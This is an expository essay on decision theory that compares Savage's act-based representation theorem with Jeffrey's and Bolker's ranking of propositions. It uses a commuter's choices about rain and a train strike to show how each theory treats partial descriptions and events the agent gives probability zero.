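# Preferences over partial descriptions of the world and choices conditional on disbelieved events

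## What a ranking of preferences should tell us, and what Savage's theory leaves out (1926–1954)

Decision theory studies how an agent's choices relate to what the agent believes and values. It starts from a ranking of preferences, which records which things the agent would rather have than others. A *preference representation* is a formal account of such a ranking. It specifies what kinds of things the agent ranks and how beliefs and values combine to produce the order. Someone who knows what she believes and wants can use this account to work out what to choose, and an observer who sees only her choices can use it to try to infer what she believes and wants.

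Suppose a commuter takes the train to work and is certain that there will be no train strike tomorrow. We might want an account of her preferences to tell us how much she minds rain, even though "it rains tomorrow" leaves nearly everything about tomorrow unsaid. We might also want to know whether she would walk or wait for a bus if there were a strike, since she may have a settled answer despite being certain that there won't be one. Neither question has a straightforward answer in the theory that the American statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954, which is still the best-known account of rational choice under uncertainty.

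### Measuring beliefs through choices

The *probability* an agent gives a claim measures, from 0 to 1, how confident she is that it is true, and the *utility* of an outcome measures how much she values it. The *expected utility* of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. *Decision Theory* (Bradley 2014) gives the example of someone who can walk to an appointment or take a bus. Walking makes him a little late whatever the traffic, which has utility −1. The bus has utility −2 in heavy traffic and 1 in light traffic, and he thinks the two equally likely. The bus has expected utility 0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × 1 = −0.5, which is higher than −1, so he should take it. Walking would have the higher expected utility only if the probability of heavy traffic were above two thirds.

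Ramsey (1931), in *Truth and probability*, written in 1926, argued that the odds at which a person will bet measure her degrees of belief. Bradley (2004), in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, explains that Ramsey was interested in partial belief as a cause of action, and thought the notion indefinite without a way, at least in principle, to measure it. Bets can also measure utilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives the example of a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. If she is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's.

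This relies on a *representation theorem*, a proof that for any ranking that obeys certain axioms, there are probabilities and utilities that reproduce the ranking by a stated formula. Ramsey proposed axioms for such a theorem but never gave a full proof.

### Savage's states, consequences and acts

In the revised edition of his 1954 book, *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) starts with what the agent is uncertain about. A *world*, which Savage calls a "state", is a description complete enough to answer every question that can be posed in the model. A *proposition* is a claim that may be true or false. Savage treats it as the set of states in which it is true, and calls that set an event. His example is a dozen eggs, each good or rotten, which gives 2¹² = 4,096 states. The proposition "the brown egg is rotten" is a *partial description* because it specifies the condition of one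 egg and leaves the other eleven open. It is true in 2¹¹ = 2,048 states.

Anything that may happen to the person is a *consequence*, and an *act* is a function that assigns a consequence to every state. Acts in this sense include whole plans. Savage's cook, who may be about to break a rotten egg into a good omelet, chooses among acts such as breaking it into the bowl and having toast in case of disaster. What looks like a string of decisions becomes one choice of a policy, which the agent makes now. So the commuter's conduct in a strike is already part of her act. Here are two of her plans, with made-up utilities in brackets:

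| Plan | No strike, dry | No strike, rain | Strike, dry | Strike, rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train; walk if there is a strike | on time, dry (10) | on time, damp (8) | late, dry (4) | late, soaked (0) |
| Train; bus if there is a strike | on time, dry (10) | on time, damp (8) | late, after a wait under shelter (3) | late, after a wait under shelter (3) |

The most famous of Savage's axioms is the *sure-thing principle*. He motivates it with the example of a businessman who would buy a property if he knew the Republicans would win the next election, and would also buy it if he knew the Democrats would win, so he buys it without knowing who will win. Under the formal axiom, if two acts have the same consequences outside some event E, the preference between them must depend only on their consequences inside E, so replacing the shared consequences with any other shared consequences must not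 change the preference.

From this and his other axioms Savage proves that there are a probability measure *P* on the states and a utility function *u* on the consequences such that the agent prefers whichever act has the higher value of

U(f) = Σ P(s) · u(f(s)),

where the sum runs over the states *s* (for infinitely many states an integral takes its place). *P* is unique, and *u* is unique apart from the choice of a zero and a unit, as with temperature. It is a striking result. Nobody has assumed that the agent has degrees of belief at all, and they come out of the ranking anyway.

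### Acts nobody could perform

The price is in what the agent has to rank. Savage extracts probabilities by comparing bets. If she would rather have a prize on condition that it rains than the same prize on condition that a coin lands heads, then rain is more probable to her than heads. To order all events in this way, her ranking must contain a bet on each of them. To establish which of two consequences is the better prize, Savage compares *constant acts*, which yield the same consequence in every state. His sixth axiom, which turns "more probable than" into numbers, brings in further hybrids. It requires that whenever she prefers one act to another, one can cut the states into finitely many events so small that putting any consequence whatever in place of either act's own, on any single one of them, leaves the preference standing. (No finite set of states is fine enough for this. Savage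 suggests imagining a coin that one tosses as many times as necessary, so the four columns above are a coarse view of a much larger table.)

The ranking therefore has to cover every function from states to consequences. The commuter's table has four states and five distinct consequences, which gives 5⁴ = 625 acts. One of them leaves her late and soaked in all four states, including the dry one in which the trains are running. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example, a "miserable wet stroll" that comes about whether or not it rains, and remarks that no agent could choose it even in principle.

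A defender can reply that an agent need not hold all 625 preferences, so long as she could add the missing ones without contradicting herself. Most decision theorists accept roughly this defence of the assumption that rankings are complete. Joyce (1999), in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, denies that it works for constant acts, because the added preferences would concern prospects that a reasonable agent may regard as impossible. That seems right, because the commuter would have to rank things she believes could not happen, which is different from making up her mind about something she has not considered.

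Savage makes matters harder for himself by insisting on full descriptions of consequences. He imagines someone who can afford either a bathing suit or a tennis racket before a picnic. She prefers the bathing suit, but would reverse that preference if she learned that the picnic would not be near water. This seems to violate his third axiom, under which learning an event never changes the order of consequences. He answers that consequences are things like a refreshing swim with friends, or sitting on a shadeless beach twiddling a new racket while the friends swim, and that owning a racket is not a consequence. Bradley finds the same difficulty in his bus example, since how much the ticket price matters depends on whether a medical emergency or an unexpected bill also arises.

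But full descriptions of consequences conflict with unrestricted acts. If "soaked" is fully described as "soaked by rain on the way to work", then an act that leaves the commuter soaked in a dry state assigns that state a consequence that contradicts it. Less detailed descriptions avoid the contradiction, but then the value of a consequence again varies with the state.

Taken to the limit, Savage's theory would require a person to choose now a single policy for the rest of her life, in the light of every possible state of the universe. Savage himself calls this "utterly ridiculous", and adds that people cannot even plan a picnic or play chess that way. His remedy is to work in *small worlds*, models that neglect most distinctions, so that one state of the model corresponds to a set of states of a larger one. He admits that he cannot formulate criteria for selecting a small world and leaves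 it to judgement and experience. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, accepts this restriction and complains that Savage's modern followers apply the theory everywhere. According to Bradley, Savage never found a satisfactory way of converting a large problem into a small one that meets the theory's conditions. Blume, Easley and Halpern (2021), in *Constructive Decision Theory*, point out that people face choices described in ordinary language ("buy the shares, or do nothing") and that the analyst supplies the states and outcomes.

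Where, then, does "it rains tomorrow" stand in the commuter's ranking? Nowhere. It is an event, and she ranks acts. One can find out how probable she thinks rain is by offering her bets on it, but a person who bets on rain may hate rain. What one can do is fix an act *f* and average its utility over the rainy states, in proportion to their probabilities:

Σ P(s) · u(f(s)) / P(rain), summing over the states in which it rains.

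Since she will take the train, this gives 8 for rain and 10 for dry weather, so she would rather it stayed dry. The answer is sensible, but the analyst has to calculate it from *P* and *u* after the theorem has supplied them, and must first specify which plan she will follow. In Richard Jeffrey's 1965 theory, the agent ranks propositions such as "it will rain" directly.

### Preference given an event

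The question about the strike looks more promising, because Savage does define preference conditional on an event. He compares acts *f* and *g* given E by altering them so that they agree outside E, leaving them unchanged inside E, and seeing which altered act the agent prefers. The sure-thing principle guarantees that the result is the same whatever the altered acts share outside E. Savage also shows that this definition fits the ordinary idea of deciding after learning the facts. Suppose the agent will learn whether E is true and then choose between *f* and *g*. Beforehand, she has four plans, since she can pick either act for the case where E is true and either for the case where it is false. A plan that has her choose *g* when E is true can be best only if she does not prefer *f* to *g* given E.

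The commuter's two plans already agree outside the strike, so the comparison is ready-made. In general, for acts altered in this way, everything outside E cancels and the difference in expected utility is

U(f) − U(g) = Σ P(s) · [u(f(s)) − u(g(s))], summing over the states in E.

If P(E) = 0, every term is zero, so the agent is indifferent between *f* and *g* given E, whatever *f* and *g* are. Savage calls such an event *null*. He also assumes that at least one consequence is better than another. If P(E) is positive, the difference between getting the better consequence in E and getting the worse one is positive, so E is not null. An event is therefore null exactly when its probability is zero.

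The commuter is certain that there will be no strike. If she puts the chance of rain at 0.3, both of her plans have expected utility 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 = 9.4, so she is indifferent between them. She is also indifferent between these and a plan that differs only in that she throws a month's salary into the river if there is a strike. A best plan may therefore contain any instruction for the strike. She may be clear that she would take the bus in a strike, but nobody could discover this from her ranking of acts.

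The same obstacle can spoil an experiment. Savage describes a hot man who may have a swim, a shower or a beer. If he only picks the swim, the experimenter doesn't learn how he compares the other two. W. Allen Wallis suggested asking him to rank all three, drawing two at random, and giving him whichever of those he ranked higher. His order for shower and beer then matters, because those two may be drawn together. Savage adds that the man must not regard any of the draws as virtually impossible. If he ranked the swim first and were sure it would always be drawn, he could put shower and beer in either order and expect to lose nothing. An experimenter can make the draw convincing, but it is much harder to get the commuter to take a strike seriously.

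### Improbable, disbelieved and impossible events

"She doesn't think there will be a strike" can mean several things, and they behave differently.

There is no difficulty if she thinks a strike very improbable. Suppose she gives it probability 0.01 and thinks it has no bearing on the weather. Given a strike, walking is worth 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 0 = 2.8 and the bus is worth 3, so the plan with the bus is better by 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002. The margin is tiny, but the order is definite and would be the same if the probability of a strike were one in a million. Ordinary conditional probability also works here, because the probability of B given D is P(B and D)/P(D), which is defined whenever P(D) is above zero.

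She may instead *disbelieve* it, giving it probability zero while granting that it is logically possible. In a strike, waiting for the bus is better than walking exactly when the chance of rain given a strike exceeds 1/4. That chance is the probability of rain and a strike divided by the probability of a strike, which here is 0/0. Starting with a very small probability of a strike and letting it shrink does not settle the choice, because the result depends on how it shrinks. If strikes go with ordinary weather, the chance of rain given a strike is 0.3 and she waits for the bus, but if drivers mostly strike on fine days, it may be 0.1 and she walks. As Savage notes, Bayes' rule also implies that a hypothesis with probability zero keeps that probability whatever one observes. The commuter could walk past pickets outside the station, provided she had thought pickets possible for some other reason,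 and remain certain that there was no strike.

We can't always give every possible event a positive probability, though doing so may be sensible for strikes. At most *n* mutually exclusive events can have probability 1/*n* or more, so in a model with a continuum of exclusive possibilities, nearly all of them must get zero. If the commuter does give a strike a positive probability, she ought to accept some sacrifice on an ordinary day, perhaps a tiny one, for a better plan in the strike. Someone who would accept none may still have a view about what to do if there is a strike.

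A logically impossible event is one that is true in no state, such as an egg's being both rotten and good. There is nothing to plan for, because two acts cannot differ in a state that does not exist. Savage's definition makes this event null too, so the ranking is the same whether an event is disbelieved or impossible. He knew that others distinguished the two. The mathematician Bernard Koopman held that if a marksman fires at a wall, a given point on the bullet is more likely to strike a given line on the wall than the bullet is to land nowhere, although both events have numerical probability zero. Savage replied that he did not think the agent would distinctly prefer to stake a gain on the line, and that the choice between the two idealizations was a matter of taste. He also allowed us to leave out of the model states that the person regards as virtually impossible. This does little harm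 in Koopman's example, but if we leave the strike out of the commuter's model, we can no longer use the model to ask what she would choose if there were a strike.

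## Jeffrey and Bolker rank propositions instead of acts (1965–1967)

In Savage's theory the agent has beliefs about events, values consequences and ranks acts. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave up this division in his 1965 book *The Logic of Decision*. He treats acts, states and consequences all as propositions, and the agent believes each to some degree and ranks them. "It rains tomorrow", "there is a train strike", "I take the train" and "I arrive soaked" all belong to one *algebra*, a collection that contains the negation of each of its propositions and the disjunction ("A or B") of any two. The commuter can therefore rank rain against dry weather without settling on a plan first.

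Roughly, an agent prefers one proposition to another if she would rather learn that the first is true than that the second is. Acts differ from other propositions only in that she can make them true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that she then assesses her own options from something like a third-person perspective, which is arguably a weakness of the theory, though perhaps without consequences.

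Jeffrey calls the value of a proposition its *desirability*. It is the average value of the ways the proposition could be true, weighted by how probable each is given that the proposition is true. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, explains the idea with Savage's own example of a consequence, a refreshing swim with friends. The swimmer might get cramp, and if she does she might drown, so the value of the swim depends on how likely she thinks these things are. Savage has to stop somewhere and call the result a consequence. Jeffrey doesn't have to, because the desirability of the swim averages over cramp and no cramp, and the desirability of the swim with cramp averages over drowning and surviving.

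### The averaging rule

For two incompatible propositions A and B, the rule is

des(A or B) = [P(A)des(A) + P(B)des(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

The weight on des(A) is P(A)/[P(A) + P(B)], which is the probability of A given that one of the two is true.

Suppose now that the commuter thinks a strike quite possible. Here are new made-up numbers for her, with a last column that multiplies each probability by the desirability beside it:

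| Proposition | Probability | Desirability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, trains run | 0.3 | 4 | 1.2 |
| Rain, strike | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dry, trains run | 0.5 | 10 | 5.0 |
| Dry, strike | 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 |

Rain can come with or without a strike, so

des(rain) = (1.2 + 0) / (0.3 + 0.1) = 3.

In the same way, des(dry) = 5.2/0.6 ≈ 8.67, des(strike) = 0.2/0.2 = 1 and des(trains run) = 6.2/0.8 = 7.75. Rain is therefore about 5.67 units less desirable to her than dry weather. A third of a unit of this difference comes from what rain indicates about strikes rather than from getting wet. The probability of a strike is 1/4 given rain but only 1/6 given dry weather, and if it were 1/6 in both cases, des(rain) would be 3.33 instead of 3.

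We can also ask how good her prospects are overall, which is the desirability of the *tautology*, a proposition that is true whatever happens, such as "it rains or it doesn't". Dividing the possibilities by weather gives 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 8.67 = 6.4. Dividing them by whether there is a strike gives 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 7.75 = 6.4. The two must agree, because both add up the last column of the table and divide by the total probability. If we write W(A) for P(A) × des(A), the averaging rule amounts to

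W(A or B) = W(A) + W(B) for incompatible A and B,

and a sum does not depend on how one groups its terms.

The same holds when more detail is added. Suppose the commuter remembers that on rainy days with trains she may or may not have her umbrella. With it (probability 0.2) the day has value 5, and without it (probability 0.1) it has value 2. The average is (1.0 + 0.2)/0.3 = 4, the value already in the table, so the other calculations don't change. Savage lacked criteria for choosing a small world, and Jeffrey's theory removes much of the need for them because coarse and fine descriptions give the same answer. But it doesn't help the commuter find the number 4. If she guesses the value of a rainy day with trains and forgets the umbrella, her guess may be wrong, and the rule only specifies which finer judgements it should match.

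(The rule does require incompatible propositions. Rain and a strike can occur together, and averaging 3 and 1 would count that case twice. To value "rain or a strike" she must add three separate rows of the table, which gives 1.4/0.5 = 2.8.)

### What the agent no longer has to imagine

The four rows of the table yield 2⁴ − 1 = 15 propositions to rank, excluding the contradiction, compared with 625 acts in Savage's version. More importantly, none of the 15 has the commuter soaked by rain on a dry day.

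Jeffrey thought the theory's main advantage was that it does without artificial gambles. Broome gives the example of a gamble in which tomorrow's weather is fine if a coin lands heads. Someone can rank this gamble only by imagining that coins control the weather. In Jeffrey's theory, the agent instead ranks propositions joined with "or", which she can do without changing the probabilities she gives them or her beliefs about what causes what.

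Jeffrey's theory also doesn't require the analyst to find states whose probabilities are independent of the agent's choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a smoker who wonders whether to quit. She may enjoy a life of any given length more if she smokes. If we take life spans as the states, Savage's sure-thing principle then implies that she should smoke, even though smoking makes the shorter lives more probable. Savage's followers would have to redescribe the states, perhaps as ways her body might respond to tobacco. Jeffrey can use life spans because he weights each by its probability given that she smokes, or given that she quits.

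Causal decision theorists object to the theory's use of these conditional probabilities, because an act can be good evidence for something it does nothing to cause. Broome thinks that the objection may be right about decisions, but that the theory is still a good account of how valuable it would be for a proposition to be true.

The commuter can now also answer her other question, what she would do in a strike, by comparing "there is a strike and I take the bus" with "there is a strike and I walk". Both are propositions in the algebra, and each has a desirability as long as she gives it a positive probability.

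Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, object to the merger of acts, states and consequences. They accept that Savage's concepts are awkward, but hold that repairing them requires keeping them distinct. They quote the mathematician Ethan Bolker's own remark that the theory blurs "the often useful distinction among acts, consequences and events". This seems a fair complaint about a theory of choice, where we need to know which propositions are up to the agent. It has less force against a theory of how she values rain, because the distinction was the obstacle to assigning rain a value.

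### Bolker's axioms

So far we have assumed probabilities and desirabilities and calculated a ranking from them. A representation theorem goes the other way, from the ranking to the numbers. Bolker proved one for Jeffrey's theory, first as pure mathematics in *Functions resembling quotients of measures* (Bolker 1966), and then for philosophers in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (Bolker 1967). In *The Logic of Decision* (Bolker 1998), a talk in Jeffrey's honour that shares its title with Jeffrey's book, he recalls that in the 1960s he originally wanted to prove theorems for the logic of quantum mechanics, where the expected value of a measured quantity also averages.

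Some of his assumptions concern the propositions themselves. They must form a *complete atomless Boolean algebra*. "Complete" means that the algebra contains the disjunction of any collection of mutually incompatible members, even an infinite one. "Atomless" means that for every proposition except the contradiction there is a stronger one, also not contradictory, that implies it. "It rains" follows from "it rains and this coin lands heads", which follows from "it rains and this coin lands heads twice", and so on without end. Every description can therefore be more detailed, and the swimmer's regress from swim to cramp to drowning never reaches a bottom. The algebra can't contain a proposition that is true in exactly one world, since no consistent proposition would be stronger than it. (Whether an agent needs worlds at all became a matter of dispute much later.)

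Mongin and Baccelli give an example of such an algebra. The propositions are the measurable subsets of the interval from 0 to 1, roughly those that have a definite length, and two subsets count as the same proposition if they differ only by something of length zero. One can always cut a subset of positive length into smaller ones. A single point has length zero, so it counts as the same proposition as the empty set, which is the contradiction.

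The agent ranks every member of the algebra except the contradiction. Her ranking must satisfy four axioms.

*Ordering* requires that she can compare any two propositions, and that if she ranks A at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, she ranks A at least as high as C.

*Continuity* applies when A lies strictly between B and C in her ranking and is the limit of a sequence of ever broader or ever narrower propositions. It requires that, from some point on, the propositions in the sequence also lie between B and C. Without this axiom, adding a possibility to a proposition could make its rank jump however improbable the possibility was, which cannot happen with an ordinary average.

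The *averaging* axiom says that if A and B are incompatible and she prefers A to B, then she prefers A to "A or B" and "A or B" to B. If she is indifferent between A and B, she is also indifferent between each of them and "A or B". So a proposition can't be better than every way it could be true, or worse than every way. Broome points out that this is much weaker than the corresponding axiom in theories of gambles, which covers mixtures of two prospects with any probabilities, while averaging covers only the mixture "A or B".

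*Impartiality* applies when A, B and C are incompatible with one another and an agent is indifferent between A and B but not between A and C. If she is also indifferent between "A or C" and "B or C", she must be indifferent between "A or D" and "B or D" for every D that is incompatible with both A and B.

Impartiality makes it possible to test whether two equally desirable propositions are equally probable. We join each to a third proposition, C, that differs from them in desirability, and see whether the agent is indifferent between the results. Suppose we split the commuter's rainy days with trains into those with morning rain (probability 0.2) and those with evening rain (0.1), each with value 4. If C is "dry, strike", which has probability 0.1 and value 2, then "morning rain or a dry strike" is worth 1.0/0.3 = 3.33, and "evening rain or a dry strike" is worth 0.6/0.2 = 3. She prefers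 the one with morning rain, because morning rain is more probable and so raises the average more. If C is instead "dry, trains run", worth 10, she prefers the one with evening rain (9 against 8.29), because evening rain lowers the average less. Had morning and evening rain been equally probable, she would have been indifferent both times. Impartiality requires that if the test finds two propositions equally probable with one choice of C, it finds them so with all others.

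Almost everyone who discusses the theory finds this axiom the least satisfactory. Jeffrey wrote that it "is there because we need it", and that our prior belief in the result justifies it. Broome objects that we can make sense of the axiom only by assuming that desirabilities are probability-weighted averages, which is what the theorem should establish. He adds that Savage's fourth axiom has the same problem. It requires that if someone would rather stake a prize on one event than on another, she has the same preference for any other prize, and we accept this because we already think that the size of a prize doesn't affect the probability of the event.

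The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers a defence. If you are indifferent between A and B, prefer C to both, and are indifferent between "A or C" and "B or C", then you must think A and B equally probable. Otherwise you would prefer the disjunction containing the less probable of the two, since it gives C a better chance. This argument is convincing if you already value disjunctions in Jeffrey's way, but other ways of valuing them also satisfy averaging.

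In his 1998 talk Bolker shows exactly how much the axiom adds. Consider the function

J(x, A) = x·P(A) − W(A).

J is zero when x is the desirability of A, negative when x is lower and positive when x is higher. For any fixed x, it is additive over incompatible propositions. Bolker notes that any function that is additive in A and increasing in x produces a ranking that obeys averaging, if we take the value of A to be the x at which the function is zero. Every averaging scale comes from some such function. Impartiality holds exactly when J has the simple form above, with one probability measure and one W for all values of x. Bolker compares impartiality to the parallel postulate in geometry and calls it a "thin disguise for fair coins and arbitrary gambles".

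An agent can satisfy averaging and still violate impartiality. An ordinary average is the point at which the probability-weighted distances to the values above and below it cancel out. Suppose an agent balances the cubes of the distances instead, so that extreme values count for more. Let A have weight 0.4 and value 0, and let B have weight 0.1 and two equally weighted ways of being true, with values −1 and 1. Then A and B are both worth 0 to her. When each is joined to C, which has weight 0.4 and value 2, both disjunctions are worth 1, so by the test A and B are equally probable. When each is joined to D, which has weight 0.1 and value 3, "A or D" is worth about 1.16 and "B or D" about 1.23, so by the same test A is more probable. No probability measure fits both results. This agent may be unwise, but she isn't obviously irrational, and impartiality still rules her out.

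If the ranking satisfies all four axioms, Bolker's theorem supplies a probability measure P and a *signed measure* W (a measure that may take negative values), such that she prefers A to B exactly when

W(A)/P(A) > W(B)/P(B).

Desirability is thus a quotient of two measures, hence the title of Bolker's 1966 paper. Steele and Stefánsson (2020), in *Notes to Decision Theory*, say that the proof is rather complicated and that there seems to be no introduction to it for students.

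Joyce's *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory* argues that Bolker's theorem rests on better foundations than Savage's. Bolker's theorem doesn't require the agent to have preferences about constant acts. Its only requirements on the richness of her preferences are completeness and the absence of atoms, and Joyce finds both plausible if they mean that she could extend her ranking to an algebra that meets them. Mongin and Baccelli reply that requiring such an algebra is itself a severe restriction. Someone who wants Savage's formula for a finite set of states can use other theorems, such as that of Anscombe and Aumann (1963), whereas the finite versions of Bolker's theorem show only that suitable probabilities and utilities exist, not how many sets of them would work.

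### Many probabilities for one ranking

In Savage's theory the agent's ranking determines her probabilities. In Bolker's it usually does not. Write V for desirability, choose four numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and replace P and V by

P′ = P(cV + d) and V′ = (aV + b)/(cV + d).

The new P′ equals cW + dP, so it adds up over incompatible propositions because W and P do. The new product P′V′ equals aW + bP and adds up for the same reason. The averaging rule therefore holds for the new pair. P′ is a probability measure if cV + d is positive for every proposition and equals 1 for the tautology. As for the ranking, a little algebra gives

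V′(A) − V′(B) = (ad − bc)[V(A) − V(B)] / [(cV(A) + d)(cV(B) + d)].

The denominator is positive, so if ad − bc is also positive, V′ ranks A above B exactly when V does. Bolker also proved the converse, that any two pairs representing the same ranking are related in this way.

Take *a* = 1, *b* = 0, *c* = 0.05 and *d* = 0.68. For the commuter's tautology, 0.05 × 6.4 + 0.68 = 1, as it should, and ad − bc = 0.68. The new numbers are:

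| Proposition | P | V | P′ | V′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, trains run | 0.50 | 10 | 0.590 | 8.47 |
| Dry | 0.60 | 8.67 | 0.668 | 7.78 |
| Trains run | 0.80 | 7.75 | 0.854 | 7.26 |
| Tautology | 1 | 6.4 | 1 | 6.4 |
| Rain, trains run | 0.30 | 4 | 0.264 | 4.55 |
| Rain | 0.40 | 3 | 0.332 | 3.61 |
| Dry, strike | 0.10 | 2 | 0.078 | 2.56 |
| Strike | 0.20 | 1 | 0.146 | 1.37 |
| Rain, strike | 0.10 | 0 | 0.068 | 0 |

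The propositions have the same order in both columns of values, but one commuter thinks the chance of rain is 0.40 and the other thinks it is about 0.33. Compared with the first commuter, the second gives a higher probability and a lower value to every proposition that is better than her overall prospects.

P and P′ don't even agree on which propositions are more probable. For example, a portion of the dry days with trains, perhaps chosen by tossing coins, could have value 10 and be less probable than a rainy strike under P (0.09 against 0.10) but more probable under P′ (0.106 against 0.068). Steele and Stefánsson explain that some disagreement of this sort is unavoidable, because Villegas proved in 1964 that if two probability functions on an infinite domain order all propositions the same way, they must be the same function.

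The ranking does fix the relative probability of two equally desirable propositions, because the factor cV + d is the same for both. This is why the impartiality test compares only propositions between which the agent is indifferent. The ranking also fixes the probability of any proposition exactly as desirable as the tautology. For example, if the commuter doesn't care how a coin lands, and the result has no bearing on anything she does care about, her ranking fixes the probability of heads.

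The range of probabilities that fit her preferences depends on the range of her values. Suppose every proposition, however detailed, is worth between 0 and 10 to her. Then cV + d stays positive as long as *c* is between about −0.28 and 0.16, and the probability of rain can be anything from about 0.19 to 0.78. If some propositions were worth −100 to her and others 100, with the numbers in the first table unchanged, the probability of rain would have to lie between about 0.387 and 0.415. If her values have no limit in either direction, *c* must be 0, because a positive *c* makes cV + d negative for some sufficiently bad proposition, and a negative *c* makes it negative for some sufficiently good one. Then *d* = 1 and P′ = P, so the probabilities are unique, and the desirabilities are unique apart from the choice of a zero and a unit.

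Values that are unlimited in only one direction don't help, and may not mean much. If the commuter's values came arbitrarily close to 10 but never reached it, we could choose *c* and *d* so that cV + d shrank towards zero as V approached 10. V′ would then have no upper limit, although nothing about her would have changed. No transformation can make values bounded if they are unlimited in both directions, but Broome admits that it is unclear what is special about the preferences of someone with such values. Jeffrey gave a condition on the ranking that is necessary and sufficient for them, which Broome finds intuitively opaque. Mongin and Baccelli call the requirement artificial.

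This looseness arises because Jeffrey's theory leaves out impossible gambles. Savage's bets separate how likely rain is from how much the agent likes it, whereas in Jeffrey's theory rain always comes with its own consequences. Joyce restores uniqueness by starting from the agent's judgements about which propositions are more probable as well as from her preferences. But then her beliefs can no longer be derived from her preferences alone, and they are harder to infer for an observer who sees only her choices.

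### Two measures and a picture

We can state this more symmetrically with two probability measures. If no value is negative, rescaling W to equal 1 for the tautology gives a second probability measure, Q, and the desirability of A is Q(A)/P(A), apart from the unit. To get the commuter's Q, we divide the products in the first table by 6.4, which gives 0.1875 for rain with trains, 0 for rain with a strike, 0.78125 for a dry day with trains and 0.03125 for a dry strike. When she learns something, she can update both measures by conditional probability, and their quotient still ranks whatever remains possible.

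Neither measure has a special claim to be her beliefs. We can mix them,

P′ = αP + (1 − α)Q and Q′ = βQ + (1 − β)P,

and the new quotient gives the same ranking, provided that P′ stays positive and the mixture does not reverse the order. As before, the order survives when the determinant of the four coefficients is positive:

αβ − (1 − α)(1 − β) = α + β − 1 > 0.

α + β must therefore be greater than 1. At α = β = 1/2 the two measures coincide, so every proposition has the value 1 and all propositions rank equally. At α = β = 0 the measures swap, and the best proposition becomes the worst. The change that moved the probability of rain from 0.40 to 0.33 has α = 0.68 and β = 1. The new probability is 68 per cent P and 32 per cent Q, which for rain gives 0.68 × 0.4 + 0.32 × 0.1875 = 0.332.

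We can also draw it by giving each proposition an arrow from the origin, with P(A) as its horizontal coordinate and W(A) as its vertical one. Rain goes to (0.4, 1.2) and dry weather to (0.6, 5.2). The desirability of a proposition is the slope of its arrow. We join incompatible propositions by placing their arrows end to end, so "rain or dry" goes to (1, 6.4). In the drawing, the averaging axiom means that the sum of two arrows points in a direction between them. We can turn, stretch or slant the whole picture to represent the same ranking with other numbers, as long as every arrow still points to the right, since its horizontal coordinate is a probability. We can't reflect the picture, because that would reverse the order of the slopes.

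The directions of the arrows determine whether the probability axis is unique. If all the arrows lie within a wedge narrower than a half-plane, we can slant the picture a little and they will still point to the right, so many directions can serve as the axis. If some arrows come arbitrarily close to straight up and others to straight down, even the slightest slant makes at least one point to the left, so only one direction can serve. Bolker describes the same contrast by the dimension of a cone of positive measures, where dimension one gives the "classic" uniqueness of other theories and dimension two the "weird" uniqueness of his and Jeffrey's.

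### No place for probability zero

The contradiction has P = 0 and W = 0, so its arrow is a single point at the origin, with no slope and no rank. Bolker's axioms allow nothing else to have probability zero. Suppose that A and B are incompatible, that the agent prefers A to B, and that P(B) = 0. The averaging rule then gives

des(A or B) = [P(A)des(A) + 0] / [P(A) + 0] = des(A),

so she is indifferent between "A or B" and A. But the averaging axiom requires her to prefer A. The same happens if B is the better of the two. Every proposition in the ranking must therefore have a positive probability.

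According to Broome, Bolker's defence was that we can leave out of the algebra any proposition to which the agent gives probability zero. The proposition that a bullet strikes Koopman's line on the wall, which is possible but has probability zero, then becomes identical to a contradiction. Broome thinks this may be all right for one person, but if several people rank the same propositions, the theory assumes that they all give probability zero to the same ones. Mongin and Baccelli call the restriction unpalatable and note that Savage's system, though demanding, avoids it. They think zero-probability events matter a great deal in game theory, and also for a single agent who makes decisions over time.

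*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, a recent essay defending Jeffrey and Bolker, treats the exclusion as a merit because a model of an agent should include only events she considers genuinely possible. That is a good reason to leave out acts that would result in someone getting soaked on a dry day. In the discussion of the essay, a defender adds that remarks about options someone turned down are often lessons for similar choices in the future. But the commuter who is certain there will be no strike may never face a similar choice, and she can still have a view about whether she would walk or take the bus if there were one.

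Savage's theory at least contained her two plans, although it made her indifferent between them. Bolker's algebra doesn't contain "there is a strike and I take the bus", "there is a strike and I walk", or even the strike itself. Her own options can drop out in the same way. *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory* points out that once someone is certain she will do A, Jeffrey's formula leaves the desirability of not doing A undefined, though Jeffrey sets it to zero by convention. A commuter who has firmly decided on the train can no longer compare the bus with walking, even if that comparison helped her decide.

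## Inferring another agent's beliefs and desires from its ranking of propositions (1974–1990)

Jeffrey's theory does not cover claims that an agent has ruled out, but for the claims it does cover, it is easier for an observer to apply than Savage's. To apply Savage's theory to a stranger, an observer must know how she divides the world into states and which consequences she cares about. To apply Jeffrey's, he needs to know only which of two claims she would rather have true. The commuter's value for "it rains and the trains run" already averages over days with and without an umbrella, so the observer can ask her about rain without considering umbrellas.

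He does need to know what the claims mean to her. This is harder than it sounds if he doesn't speak her language.

### Interpreting a stranger's sentences

The philosopher David Lewis asked in 1974 how we could work out someone's beliefs and desires from scratch. According to Elliott's *Betting against the Zen Monk* (2019), Lewis relied mainly on two principles: we should attribute beliefs and desires that make the person's behaviour rational, and they should be reasonable given the life she has lived.

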